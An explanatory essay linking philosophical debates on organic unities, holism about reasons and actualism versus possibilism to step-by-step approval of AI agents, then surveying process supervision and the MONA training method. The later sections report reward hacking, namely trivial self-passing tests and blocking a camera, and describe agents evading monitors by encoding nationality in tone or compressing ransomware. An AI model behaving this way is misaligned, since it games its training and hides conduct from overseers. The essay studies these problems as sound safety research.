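Fletcher's count is right for a single part, but if every part can change value, the conditionality view requires more values than Moore's reading. A plan of ten steps has 1,023 possible combinations of one or more steps, and Moore's reading requires a value for each. The conditionality view requires a value for each step in each of the 512 possible combinations of the other nine, including none of them, or 5,120 in total. Brown's complaint therefore has some force as a point about the number of values to record, although no reviewer could supply them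 all on either view.

(Dancy's own view has a further complication. A part can contribute less value to a whole than it has there, so the values in a column like the last one above need not add up to the total.)

### Whether changing parts rescue addition

The values in the conditionality column do add up, which might seem to restore the advantages of measuring value like length. In Chisholm's example, a defender of the view can say that the music (b) becomes better than painting a when someone contemplates the music together with painting c. Adding c then no longer reverses the order of a and b, so monotonicity holds within any one situation.

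Erik Carlson doubts that this works. Instead of the music improving, painting c could equally improve alongside music, or get worse next to its double. On either of those accounts the order within the situation is still reversed, and the only apparent reason to prefer the account on which the music improves is that it saves monotonicity.

The charity example allows the same choice. Instead of re-scoring the deadline letter from +2 to −11, one could leave it at +2 and re-score the second search from 0 to −13, on the ground that looking up the bereaved to press them for money is vile. The total is again −10. If the charity sends a thank-you letter worth +1 instead, the search stays at 0. The deadline letter by itself still scores higher than the thank-you letter, but the search plus the deadline letter comes to −11, while the search plus the thank-you letter comes to +1. Monotonicity therefore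 fails again, even though the parts have changed value as the conditionality view allows.

In another of Carlson's cases, the account that preserves monotonicity is implausible as well as arbitrary. Alf and Beth commit equally bad crimes, but only Beth is punished. Beth's crime together with Beth's punishment is less bad than Alf's crime together with Beth's punishment, because the person who commits a crime should be the one who suffers for it. To preserve monotonicity, one has to say that Beth's crime is now less bad than Alf's. It is more natural to say that the crimes are still equally bad and that the punishment is less bad when it falls on the right person.

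Restricting the comparison to things that actually happen makes it unclear how to say that it would be better for Cecil to be happy than unhappy, because he can't be both at once. Comparing values across situations brings back the original problem, but without such comparisons, too few combinations exist in any one situation to fix an additive scale. With two things and one combination of them, many sets of numbers preserve the ranking, and in most of them the parts' numbers don't add up to the whole's. The conditionality view can choose numbers that do add up, but Carlson gives good grounds to doubt that they measure value on an additive scale, as a ruler measures length.

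### Reasons that change sides

Dancy holds a parallel view about reasons for action, called *holism about reasons*, which is the claim that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one context may count against it, or not count at all, in another. Berker (2007), in *Particular Reasons*, gives two of the standard examples. The pleasure an act would give someone is usually a reason to do it, but the pleasure a person would get from torturing a cat seems to count against doing so. Having borrowed a book from someone is usually a reason to return it to them, but perhaps it is no reason at all if they had stolen it.

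Dancy treats the theft as a *disabler*, a background fact that stops another fact from being a reason, and not as a reason itself. Tsu's *Reason Holism, Individuation and Embeddedness* describes an *enabler*, a background fact that allows another fact to be a reason. In a bluffing game, for example, the fact that a statement is a lie can be a reason to make it. In the charity's case, a donor's recent loss of a spouse is a reason to contact them if the charity wants to correct its records, but a reason to leave them alone if it wants money.

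Dancy and other *particularists* use holism to argue that morality can't consist of exceptionless principles. They combine it with a second claim, that no finite formula states how the reasons in a situation combine to make an act right or wrong. Berker considers four ways to explain what a reason is, and argues that anyone who accepts both claims can no longer explain it.

- A reason for an act is something that would make the act right if nothing else mattered. Holism rules this out, because a fact might be a reason only in the company of other facts.
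- A reason for an act is something whose removal would make the act less right. Holism rules this out too, because removing one fact can change what the others count for. Dancy's example is a favour for a friend. The friendship is a reason to do it, yet doing the same for someone who isn't a friend might be even better.
- A reason for an act is something that contributes to making it right. This makes sense only if reasons combine in a fairly orderly way. Suppose that two reasons have strengths r₁ and r₂, and that the case for the act is r₁² + r₂. If r₁ is −3, it adds 9 to the case for the act, so a reason against the act helps to make it right. A particularist who says that no formula exists is in no position to exclude such combinations.
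- A reason for an act is something that simply favours it. Berker thinks this meets the same difficulty, because the reasons that favour various acts still have to combine somehow to settle what to do.

The objection does not refute holism itself. One can accept that the same fact may be a reason for an act in one situation and against it in another, as long as reasons combine in some orderly way, although particularists would then have to admit at least one kind of general principle. Berker suggests that they might do better to stop talking about separate reasons and discuss only whole situations. But they would then lose their main argument against principles, which is based on how reasons work.

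The first two explanations resemble how a reviewer might naturally assess a step, by considering it alone or by imagining the plan without it. If holism is true, neither method reliably shows what the step contributes. The charity's letter looks fine alone. Removing either the letter or the second search makes the trouble disappear, so imagining the plan without one of them doesn't show which was at fault. Moore thought that considering a thing in isolation was the proper way to find its intrinsic value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism/Holism about Value* counts this as an advantage of his view, since a holist can't rely on the test.

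### A verdict on the whole or new verdicts on the parts

If Moore is right, a reviewer who scored the charity's steps at +1, 0 and +2 made no mistake, and those scores remain correct when the steps are combined. The −13 belongs to the combination, which somebody has to assess separately. An auditor who later searches the log for the step the reviewer should have refused is making the mistake Moore warned against, of expecting to find the value of the whole in one of its parts.

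On the conditionality view there is such a step, but the reviewer's earlier approval of the same letter for a general mailing doesn't help them recognise it. The reviewer needs to judge each step afresh in the context of the plan.

This makes the conditionality view easier to fit into stepwise approval, as long as the change in value falls on a step that hasn't happened yet. In the charity's plan it can fall on the letter, which comes last. The −11 is then the difference the letter makes, since it takes the total from +1 to −10. If the agent had first scheduled the letter to everyone over 80 and then narrowed the mailing list to the newly widowed, the letter would have passed at +2 and the narrowing would have scored −13. A reviewer who remembers the earlier steps could refuse the last one in either order. But if a later step makes an earlier one bad, reassessing the earlier step comes too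 late to stop it.

The reviewer needs the same knowledge of the earlier steps whether they put −13 on the combination or −11 on the letter. Hurka showed that the totals can always agree, so switching from one reading to the other doesn't make any reviewer's problem easier.

### From value to permissibility

Moore tied permissibility to value by holding that the right act is the one that produces the most good. Whether a plan is permissible therefore depends on how its total value compares with that of the alternatives, not on whether the total is positive or negative. In the earlier example, punishing the vicious person was worth −4 and not punishing them −6, so punishment would be right if those were the only choices. The charity's plan, worth −10, is wrong on Moore's view because doing nothing would be better.

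An organic unity need not involve any wrongdoing. In Chisholm's example, someone who looks at two identical paintings when they could have had one painting and some music has perhaps spent the evening less well, but has wronged nobody. The example shows at most that a whole can be worse than its parts suggest. Showing that a series of permissible steps can be impermissible requires a further argument.

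Now suppose the vaccines are worth +50. The charity's plan then comes to +40 on both readings, and if no better plan is available, it is right on Moore's theory. Raising the penalty on the combination from −13 to −100 would avoid this conclusion, but a large enough supply of vaccines would outweigh that penalty too. W. D. Ross accepted organic unities but denied that the best outcome always determines what one ought to do. He thought that duties such as keeping promises often outweigh good consequences, though enough good can outweigh those duties. So someone can accept organic unities and still disagree with Moore about which acts are right.

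Holism about reasons is closer to permissibility, because it concerns what counts for and against acts. But two essays that Hooker describes give grounds for thinking that wrongness involves more than the balance of reasons. Stephen Darwall accepts holism but points out that the strongest moral reason isn't always an obligation, since some good acts go beyond what duty requires. People can hold one another accountable for meeting their obligations, and Darwall thinks this requires general rules that everyone can know. R. Jay Wallace holds that an obligation to someone gives that person a claim, and a grievance if the claim is disregarded. The widowed donors would have a grievance against the charity however many vaccines it bought, and neither the −13 for the combination nor the −11 for the letter shows whose grievance it is.

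Permissibility depends on context, as value does, so the choice of recipients affects both whether the letter is permissible and how good it is. The arithmetic of value applies to permissibility only if, as Moore thought, the right act is whichever does the most good. But Moore would not have wanted a reviewer to calculate totals case by case. He thought people misjudge consequences so often that they do better to follow generally useful rules, even when breaking one seems certain to do more good.

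## Judging each step in context or the whole plan first

Even if a step's worth depends on the steps around it, a reviewer can judge one step at a time, as long as they consider what the agent has already done and will do next. Alternatively, the reviewer can judge the whole plan first and then apply that verdict to each step. Philosophers have argued about these two methods since the 1960s, often using examples of people who start something good and don't finish it.

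### Two drugs

Either of two drugs, A or B, would cure a patient, but the two together are lethal. Douglas Portmore, a philosopher at Arizona State University, used this case in a draft of his book *Commonsense Consequentialism*. Giving A seems permissible, and so does giving B, but giving both is not. Portmore concluded that a moral theory has to judge sequences of acts as well as single acts.

Richard Chappell (2009), in *Portmore on Possibilism*, replied that the single acts only need fuller descriptions, so there is no need to judge the pair. "Giving drug B" covers two different acts. Giving B to a patient who has already had A is wrong, while giving it to a patient who hasn't is permissible and perhaps obligatory.

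Suppose that a cure is worth +10, death −100, and leaving the patient untreated 0.

| | Then give B | Then don't give B |
|---|---|---|
| Give A | −100 | +10 |
| Don't give A | +10 | 0 |

Giving B to a patient who hasn't had A raises the total from 0 to +10, so B is worth +10. Giving B to a patient who has had A lowers the total from +10 to −100, so B is worth −110. Bowling and colleagues also scored each step by how much it changes the value of the history so far.

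Portmore answered in the comments under Chappell's post. He accepted both verdicts about giving B, but said that people also judge it wrong to give both drugs and that a moral theory should account for that judgement too. He added that some duties let people choose when to fulfil them, so only a series of acts can fulfil them. For instance, a lifetime of evenings at home might breach a duty to help others, even though no single evening does.

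The two philosophers agree about what the doctor should do at each moment. If a reviewer knows that the patient has had A, Chappell's method is enough to prevent the death. But if a hospital asks the reviewer to approve a protocol that prescribes A at noon and B at one o'clock, neither has been given yet, and the reviewer has to judge the two together.

### Working backward from the end

A reviewer may also need to know the later steps. Cancelling the patients' care provider scored −8 by itself, and the whole plan scored +2 only because of the enrolment that followed. A reviewer who scores each step knowing only what came before it would still refuse the cancellation.

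*Backward induction* solves this problem by starting with the last decision. Let h be everything the agent has done so far, and V(h) the value of the best result it can still reach. If the plan is complete, V(h) is simply the value of the plan. Otherwise,

V(h) = the highest V(h·a) among the actions a available after h.

This is a simple form of Bellman's equation. The usual form adds a reward for the current step to the value of what follows, and averages over chance events. The best final decision is to stop if the patient has had A and to give B if not, and both have a value of +10. The doctor can therefore give A now and then stop, or wait and give B later.

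If the rule is that a step passes when it doesn't lower V, stepwise approval meets both of the conditions it needs, provided that "acceptable" means "as good as any available plan".

- *Soundness*: if every step passes, V is the same at the end as at the start, so the finished plan is as good as any that was available.
- *Completeness*: if the finished plan is as good as any, V is again the same at the end as at the start. V can never rise along the way, because it is already the highest value within reach. So it can't have fallen either, and every step passes.

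Cancelling the care provider passes this test because it leaves V at +2, but giving B after A does not pass it because that lowers V from +10 to −100.

The method can also work for moral theories that don't rank plans by their value. A step passes if at least one permissible complete plan begins with everything done so far followed by this step. But the reviewer then needs to know which complete plans are permissible before judging any step, which is already close to judging the plan first. (Some AI researchers propose training agents on a similar kind of approval, in which an overseer rates each action with its later effects in mind.)

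### Letting the steps inherit the verdict

Portmore (2016), in *Maximalism vs. Omnism about Permissibility*, defends a theory on which the verdict on a plan comes first. One option *entails* another if a person can't do the first without doing the second. Baking a pumpkin pie entails baking a pie, and stretching before going for a run entails going for a run. A plan therefore entails each of its steps. A *maximal* option is, roughly, one that no other option entails, such as a complete course of action that leaves nothing for the person to decide.

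Let F be whatever makes acts right, such as having the best consequences or conforming to Kant's categorical imperative.

- *Omnism*: any option is permissible if and only if it has F.
- *Maximalism*: a maximal option is permissible if and only if it has F. Any other option is permissible if and only if some permissible option entails it.

Portmore thinks nearly all existing moral theories are omnist, since they apply the same test to a single act as to a whole course of action.

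Maximalism guarantees a *closure principle*, which says that if an option is permissible, any option it entails is permissible too. For example, if someone may kiss their partner passionately, they may kiss their partner. The principle also explains the ordinary inference that a person who may do something may also take the steps necessary to do it.

The closure principle applied to plans is the completeness condition. If the care plan is permissible, so is the cancellation it contains. The converse, soundness, does not follow. One permissible plan includes giving A and another includes giving B, but no permissible plan includes both. So for a maximalist, the permissibility of every step doesn't establish that the plan is permissible.

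### The problem of act versions

Portmore's main argument for maximalism is that omnism leads to a contradiction in cases like this one. A doctor, Doc, can inject a patient, Pat, with a proper dose of a drug, inject him with an improper dose, or not inject him. A proper dose would be best for everyone. Without an injection, Doc loses her medical licence and Pat suffers for a few days until another doctor gives him the drug. An improper dose kills Pat and sends Doc to prison. Doc is forming the intention to kill Pat out of racial hatred, so if she injected him, she would give him an improper dose.

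The contradiction comes from three claims.

- *Minimal consequentialism*: when the options with the best consequences are also best in every other moral respect, an option is permissible exactly when its consequences would be best.
- *Closure*: whatever a permissible option entails is permissible.
- *Non-closure of optimality*: an option with the best consequences can entail an option whose consequences would not be best.

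Let X be injecting a proper dose, and Y injecting the drug at all.

1. X would have the best consequences.
2. X is permissible exactly when X would have the best consequences, and the same goes for Y, by minimal consequentialism.
3. So X is permissible, from 1 and 2.
4. X entails Y.
5. If X is permissible and entails Y, then Y is permissible, by closure.
6. So Y is permissible, from 3, 4 and 5.
7. Y would not have the best consequences, because Doc would give an improper dose.
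8. So Y is not permissible, from 2 and 7.
9. Lines 6 and 8 contradict each other.

Most theories that give consequences any weight, not only utilitarian ones, will accept the first claim in this case, because a proper dose is also what Pat has asked for and what Doc's contract requires. The injection case supports the third claim, and Portmore thinks closure is too useful to abandon, so he gives up minimal consequentialism. On his view, Doc may inject Pat even though injecting him would in fact turn out badly, because she can't give the proper dose without injecting him.

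An omnist can reach the same verdicts by redefining F as "some morally best maximal option entails it". On that definition, the best complete plan is permissible because a best plan entails it, when the obvious reason is that it is best. This seems a fair objection to the omnist's explanation, but a reviewer gets the same verdicts either way.

Portmore has another drug case that reverses the first. Dr Singh can cure a patient by giving two drugs at once, one with each hand, but either alone would kill him. She bears him a grudge and is going to give only one, so whichever she gives will kill him. Yet she is obliged to give both, so giving each must be permissible, and nothing about either injection by itself could explain why.

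An agent that may do something may not necessarily do it in every possible way. Portmore dismisses an opposite theory, minimalism, on which any act that entails a permissible act is also permissible. On that theory, since he may feed his daughter, he may feed her shards of glass, because doing so entails feeding her. An agent makes the same mistake if it treats approval of "inject the patient" as covering any dose. A maximalist reviewer would have to approve the injection as part of a particular plan and make sure the agent can't reuse that approval for another plan.

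### How complete a plan has to be

Brown's *Maximalism and the structure of acts* (2017) studies how one act can imply another. Suppose a moral theory, whether Kantian or consequentialist, says that an act is permissible exactly when it has some property F. If permissibility passes from an act to whatever the act implies, and F doesn't, then F and permissibility can't coincide. Maximalism avoids this problem by requiring them to coincide only for maximal acts. Brown argues that closer attention to how acts imply one another strengthens the case for maximalism.

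Maximal acts may not always exist, because almost any act could be more specific. Portmore borrows an answer from Brown: an option also counts as maximal if the only options that entail it are equivalent to it in every morally relevant respect. Suppose someone wins a million dollars for thinking of any number above 10. Thinking of 11 is then as good as thinking of 12, and no further detail matters. By this standard, the charity's plan must specify the list of recipients but not the typeface of the letter.

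An option also has to be under the person's control. Portmore (2015), in *Morality, Rationality, and Performance Entailment*, notes that people can choose to punch a bag softly, but not with exactly 113.1052 newtons of force. In a case he discusses in response to Brown, a demon will kill everyone if a golfer tees off and slices the ball, and give everyone a tiny reward if he tees off without slicing it. The golfer slices about half his shots, however hard he tries not to. "Teeing off without slicing" is therefore not one of his options, and "teeing off while trying not to slice" is far too risky. The insurer's agent faces a similar problem if the new care provider can reject an enrolment. The plan to judge is then to cancel and *try* to enrol the patients, including the risk that they end up with no provider.

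Even a full list of actions may not be specific enough. In an example that Portmore adapts from Johan Gustafsson, a player agrees to a game and later takes two boxes. One visibly holds $1,000. The other holds $1 if the player already intended to take both when agreeing to play, and $1,000,001 otherwise. Two players can therefore take the same actions but leave with different amounts, $1,001 or $1,001,001. Gustafsson considers this a problem for maximalism, but Portmore replies that a maximal option includes intentions as well as actions. If Portmore is right, a full description of a plan must also state what the agent intends.

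### Professor Procrastinate

So far, backward induction has relied on the assumption that the agent will make the best choice at every later step. The best-known test of that assumption is in *Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter 1986), which adapts a case by Holly Smith. Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book and is the best person to do it. It would be best if he accepted and wrote the review. If he accepts, however, he will keep putting it off and never write it, although nothing prevents him. This would be the worst result, because nobody else would review the book either. If he declines, someone else will write an adequate review.

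*Actualists* think that what a person ought to do now depends on what they *would* do later, so Procrastinate ought to decline. *Possibilists* think it depends on what the person *could* do later, so Procrastinate ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best series of acts open to him.

*Probabilism* (2023) puts numbers on a similar case. A doctor, Stella, can give a patient two injections. Both together cure him (+10), the first alone harms him (−10), and with neither he stays ill (0). If Stella gives the first, she will freely decide not to give the second. A possibilist can apply Bellman's equation unchanged. The best result available after the first injection is +10, so Stella should give it. An actualist replaces the best later choice in the equation with the one Stella would make. The first injection then scores −10, so she should give neither.

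Both views have unwelcome consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) describes a murderer who could kill nobody but will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. Actualists must say he ought to kill one today. More generally, their view seems to let people escape obligations by being the sort of person who wouldn't meet them. Possibilism can require people to take a first step that will lead to disaster, however terrible. Possibilists reply that Procrastinate has an unconditional obligation to accept and write the review, and a conditional obligation to decline, given that he won't write it.

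Jackson and Pargetter are actualists, but they think Procrastinate has two obligations: one to decline, and one to accept and write the review. He can't meet both, but *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes their explanation of why he can still do everything he ought. He ought to decline only because he wouldn't write the review if he accepted. If he did accept and write it, that reason would no longer hold, and he would have broken no obligation.

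*The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes another of Jackson and Pargetter's distinctions, between evaluating options and selecting which options to compare. Declining is the better of Procrastinate's two immediate replies, while accepting and writing is the best of the longer courses of action. They therefore have to reject the closure principle, because on their view Procrastinate ought to accept and write but ought not to accept.

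The right answer to a yes-or-no request can depend on which alternatives the reviewer considers. Suppose a man could go to work, gamble at home or, worst of all, kill someone at home. If he doesn't gamble, he will kill. He ought to gamble if the only alternative considered is not gambling, even though going to work would be better than either gambling or killing. Likewise, a reviewer who compares a request only with what the agent would do after a refusal may approve a bad step because the agent's next idea is worse. Sending the request back with a better proposal might be preferable to either approving or refusing it.

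### Compromises

Portmore thinks the story about Procrastinate leaves out a crucial fact, which is whether he could make himself write the review by firmly resolving now to do so. If he could, he ought to accept and make that resolution. If he would put it off whatever he resolves now, then accepting and writing isn't currently one of his options, and he ought to decline. In *Précis*, Portmore gives the example of Professor Horrible, who would write the review if he intended to, but intends to accept and not write. Horrible can't use his bad intention as an excuse for declining.

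Portmore calls this view *securitism*, because it considers only the courses of action that a person can secure through their present intentions and attitudes. Chappell calls himself an actualist but says something similar about Tony, who will later beat his son unless he hits Valerie now. Chappell says that Tony ought to decide now to reform if that decision would work, and that he should hit Valerie only if no present decision would work.

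Others allow more than one kind of "ought". Michael McKinsey ranks obligations. Suppose Ben can press no button or one of three, which kill one, two and three people respectively. If he presses the third, he fails in a primary obligation to press none, a secondary one to press the first and a tertiary one to press the second. Travis Timmerman defends a hybrid view with a separate practical "ought" that takes a person's failings into account. In this practical sense, someone sometimes ought to do a wrong act now to stop themselves doing a worse one later.

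Uncertainty about the future suggests another compromise. *Probabilism* argues that if people are free, there is no fact yet about what they would freely do, only a probability. Chappell (2009), in *Actualism and Complex Actions*, proposes a simple rule for such cases, which is to start if the expected value of starting is higher than that of declining. Let b be the value of finishing, w that of starting without finishing, and s that of never starting. One should start if the probability of finishing is greater than

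(s − w) ÷ (b − w).

For Stella's injections, this is (0 + 10) ÷ (10 + 10), or 50%. It is 80% for the care plan, where finishing is worth +2 and stopping after the cancellation is worth −8.

This rule also explains why people's judgements about such cases vary. In one version of Stella's case, the first injection alone kills the patient. If that is worth −990 and the other values stay the same, she should start only if the chance of finishing is above 99%. In another version, the illness will kill him tomorrow anyway, so doing nothing might be worth −980, and a chance of just over 1% is then enough. *Probabilism* observes that actualism seems right in the first case and possibilism in the second. The numbers here are only illustrative.

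### Whether to approve the first step

A reviewer deciding whether to let an agent accept the invitation can approve or refuse but, unlike Procrastinate, can't write the book review. Possibilists discuss a similar situation when they answer an objection about advice. The objection is that a friend who knows Procrastinate won't write should tell him to decline, which seems to imply that he ought to decline. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, possibilists can agree about the advice without agreeing that he ought to decline, because the friend also ought to do the best *they* can, which is to get him to decline. Fred Feldman compares this to dealing with a child who always does the opposite of what he's told. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, nobody should tell him to turn right.

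Chappell still thinks the example counts against possibilism. An observer who knew Procrastinate's habits would be exasperated to see him accept, which suggests that accepting was a bad decision and not merely something a friend should have discouraged. But both sides can tell the reviewer to refuse the first step of a good plan if the agent won't finish the plan and stopping halfway would be worse than not starting. They disagree only about whether the agent would be doing wrong by taking that step.

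The reviewer will often review later steps too. In the first drug case, it is safe to approve A even if the agent plans to give B afterwards, as long as the reviewer will see the request for B and refuse it. The care plan is more dangerous, because if the agent never asks to enrol the patients, the reviewer can't use a veto to make it do so. So the reviewer can worry less about harmful later steps that will need approval, but has to predict whether the agent will take the later steps that the plan depends on.

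Sometimes the reviewer can make those steps more likely. Portmore imagines that Procrastinate has agreed with a colleague that whenever he accepts an invitation and copies her in, he is betting her ten thousand dollars that he will do what he accepted. With that money at stake he would write the review, so he should accept and copy her in. In the same way, the insurer could require the agent to submit the cancellation and the enrolment as a single transaction, which the system either completes or undoes.

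### What each method requires

Judging each step in context requires a record of the past and a forecast of the future. If the doctor is going to give B at one o'clock whatever happens, then giving A at noon is the fatal mistake, and the −110 should be assigned to A. A reviewer who has a perfect record but expects the doctor to stop after one drug will wrongly approve A.

The method can also fail when linked steps go to different reviewers. Suppose one pharmacist reviews requests for A and another reviews requests for B, and neither sees the other's requests. Each sees a drug that cures the patient, so both approve and he dies. Even if both know about the danger, each has to guess what the other will do. When the other approves with probability q, approving is worth 10(1 − q) − 100q and refusing is worth 10q. A pharmacist should therefore approve only if q is below 1 in 12. If both refuse,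 the patient gets neither drug.

Knowing what the other reviewer expects to happen may not help either. In another of Smith's cases, Jones is driving through a tunnel behind a slow truck and is about to change lanes illegally without accelerating. The options, from best to worst, are:

1. Stay in lane and don't accelerate.
2. Change lanes and accelerate.
3. Change lanes and don't accelerate.
4. Stay in lane and accelerate into the truck.

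Someone who judges only the steering, and assumes Jones won't accelerate, will tell her to stay in her lane. Someone who judges only the speed, and assumes she will change lanes, will tell her to accelerate. If she follows both pieces of advice, she hits the truck. Smith concluded that acts a person performs at the same time have to be judged together.

Judging the plan first avoids this problem but needs a settled plan. Chappell accepts that some sequences, such as driving to the shop, are single complex actions, because one decision now is enough to carry the person through to the end. A script that runs all its commands without stopping is similar, but an agent that chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one may change course even after a reviewer approves its written plan.

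The agent could instead submit a branching plan for what it will do in each situation. But if each of ten steps can turn out in two ways, there are 1,024 possible courses of events. Programs that check plans against moral principles may be able to examine all of these, but only if someone has foreseen what could happen at each step.

Even a sound verdict on a plan can go out of date. Jacob Ross describes a woman, Sally, whose captors will corrupt her character over the next five years. The best future she can secure today includes killing one person at the end of that time, but when the moment comes she will be able to refrain from killing anyone. Portmore's securitism therefore endorses a plan today that includes the killing, and forbids the killing when it is due. Ross proposes instead that people ought, at every moment, to do the best they can at that moment, holding fixed only what is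 not up to them then. A reviewer who followed this rule would have to reconsider an approved plan before each step, using an up-to-date record and forecast.

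## The case in AI research for overseeing steps

Most of AI researchers' reasons for overseeing steps concern the limits of human reviewers and the way AI systems learn. These reasons don't depend on whether a plan's value is the sum of the values of its parts.

Suppose a company wants an AI system to advise it on product launches and hiring. With *outcome supervision*, the company trains the system on business returns, so that it learns to recommend whatever looks good in hindsight. With *process supervision*, the company trains the system to recommend what a human supervisor, helped by good tools, judges wise in advance. Ought, a research organisation that studies how to use AI for reasoning, uses this example to contrast the two approaches in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), and argues for process supervision. The company could also combine them by having the system consider only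 actions that look good to people in advance and letting a predictor that nobody can inspect choose among them.

The case for process supervision is strongest when results are slow, hard to measure or impossible to undo. A person can usually understand one short step, such as a database query, even when nobody could follow a record of a thousand actions. If the step looks harmful, the person can refuse it before the agent takes it. A charity that judged its agent only by results would not learn about the letters until the widows complained.

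Process supervision also affects what a system learns. In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) imagine an agent that is being trained to make money and discovers that it can send out ransomware. A program that scans outgoing code catches the ransomware. If the developers keep rewarding profit and penalise only what the scanner catches, the agent may learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it. If they instead reward only steps that an overseer considers useful, compressing the code brings the agent no extra reward, because it doesn't make the step look more useful.

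### From approval to process supervision

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed *approval-directed agents* in 2014. A goal-directed agent needs a correct formula for how good each outcome is. In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano describes an agent that instead picks the action *a* with the highest V(*a*), the extent to which its human operator would consider *a* to be a good action "upon reflection". Reflection matters because a busy operator might approve a search for widowed donors, while one who had reflected would presumably ask what the search was for.

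In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI tested process supervision in mathematics. They asked people to label each line of solutions written by a version of GPT-4 as positive, negative or neutral. They used about 800,000 of these labels, on 75,000 solutions, to train a *process reward model*, which estimates whether each step is correct. They trained a second model only on whether whole solutions reached the right answer. They then generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems and used each model to pick the best one. The process model picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time, well above the second model. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from for each, the process model scored 72.9%, the second model scored 63.8%, and taking the most common answer scored 61.3%.

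The two models had learned from different solutions, so the researchers repeated the comparison with smaller models and identical solutions, using the large process model in place of human labellers. Process supervision did better again, regardless of the amount of data. In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and others had found little difference between the two methods on grade-school problems, which Lightman and colleagues attribute to the small amount of feedback on steps. The performance lost by using a safer training method is known as an *alignment tax*. Here the tax was negative because the safer method improved performance, although Lightman and colleagues didn't know whether this would hold outside mathematics.

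"Let's Verify Step by Step" showed that feedback on individual steps produces a better judge of solutions than feedback on final answers alone. The study didn't go on to train GPT-4 to score well with that judge, so its results don't show what a system would learn to do under such training.

Later work has tried to avoid the expense of human labels. A common method takes a partial solution, has a model finish it eight times, and counts the latest step as correct if any attempt reaches the right answer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, object that this measures the chance of reaching the right answer, not whether the step is correct, since a model can recover from a mistake. They tested how well reward models could find the first error in a solution, using a score that balances catching errors against passing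 correct work. A model trained on 264,000 human-labelled examples scored 56.5. One trained on 860,000 examples labelled by the automatic method scored 40.1, and one trained on the same 860,000 examples labelled by another language model scored 46.5.

Researchers have also used step checking outside mathematics and outside training. *VersaPRM* (2025) extends step scores to several other subjects, and *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) describes a checker that verifies intermediate arithmetic and where citations come from while a system is working. Checking only final answers misses some bad reasoning. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), 66 of 996 correct answers to mathematics problems came with reasoning that scored very low.

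### Short-sighted training, far-sighted approval

Rewarding individual steps doesn't by itself stop an agent from scheming across several of them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, rewards for later steps also count towards earlier ones, so an agent can learn to take an early step because of what it makes possible later. *Reward hacking* means earning a high reward in a way the designers would not want if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues call it *multi-step* if at least two of the steps are necessary for the high reward. The charity's plan has much the same structure, since it exploits someone only if it includes both the search for widows and the letter.

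Their remedy is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. "Myopic" means short-sighted, and here it describes the training. Only the overseer looks ahead.

1. The agent takes an action.
2. The overseer estimates how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task, without seeing what actually follows.
3. The training algorithm adds this approval to any immediate reward, and makes the action more or less likely in future on the basis of that sum alone.
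4. The agent takes its next action, which the algorithm treats as a fresh problem. Nothing the agent earns later counts towards the earlier action.

Ordinary training adds the discounted later rewards to rᵢ, the immediate reward for the action at step i. MONA replaces those later rewards with the overseer's approval, Aᵢ:

rᵢ + Aᵢ

The agent can still carry out long plans, but only plans whose steps make sense to the overseer as they come. If approval equalled the true value of the best continuation, this would be Bellman's equation, and MONA would find the best plan. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that if approval equals the value of letting a given expert take over, the agent will do at least as well as that expert.

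The drawback is that the agent won't learn good plans that the overseer can't follow. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably never learn such a move. This limitation would have no benefit in Go, because the rules define winning perfectly. In a task with a flawed measure of success, a baffling move that scores well could be either brilliant or a hack, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

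### The tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three small environments designed to encourage multi-step hacks. Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards in each environment.

In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model rewarded tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the problem well. After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, the agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, for example, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent earned less training reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers repeated each kind of training ten times.

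The second environment is closer to ethics. The agent summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality predicted the "right" decision every time and the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. With +1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agent reached roughly that level. The agent with ordinary training scored higher, although a monitor reading its summaries found almost no mention of nationality.

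The agent had learned to convey nationality through tone. For a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it described a very low debt-to-income ratio in its summary. For an otherwise identical English applicant, whom the rigged data marked for rejection, it warned of an extremely low margin. The monitor did not cause this concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, but it still used tone. They suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

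The third environment is a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent should push one box into the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects this. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push in both and score twice. Using the published data for neural-network agents, Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that with ordinary training the agent blocked the camera and scored twice 91.5% of the time. With MONA it never did, and it completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time. In another run, Farquhar and colleagues started with an agent that always cheated, and training it with MONA stopped the cheating.

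Much depends on where the approval comes from. In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing it on what happened when a fixed copy of the model read the summary and made the decision. The agent soon learned to slant its summaries to sway that copy, and nationality affected the decisions again. They conclude that approval should reflect whether a step seems good to the overseer, not how things turn out. The safest kind of approval is based on whether the step would help if the overseer had to finish the task personally. They expect that it will often be better to judge how useful the step is, given that the agent will carry on. Using a prediction market to set approval is riskier, since traders might spot the hidden nationality, foresee a high score and bet on it without telling anyone why. Basing approval on the actual final result recreates ordinary training.

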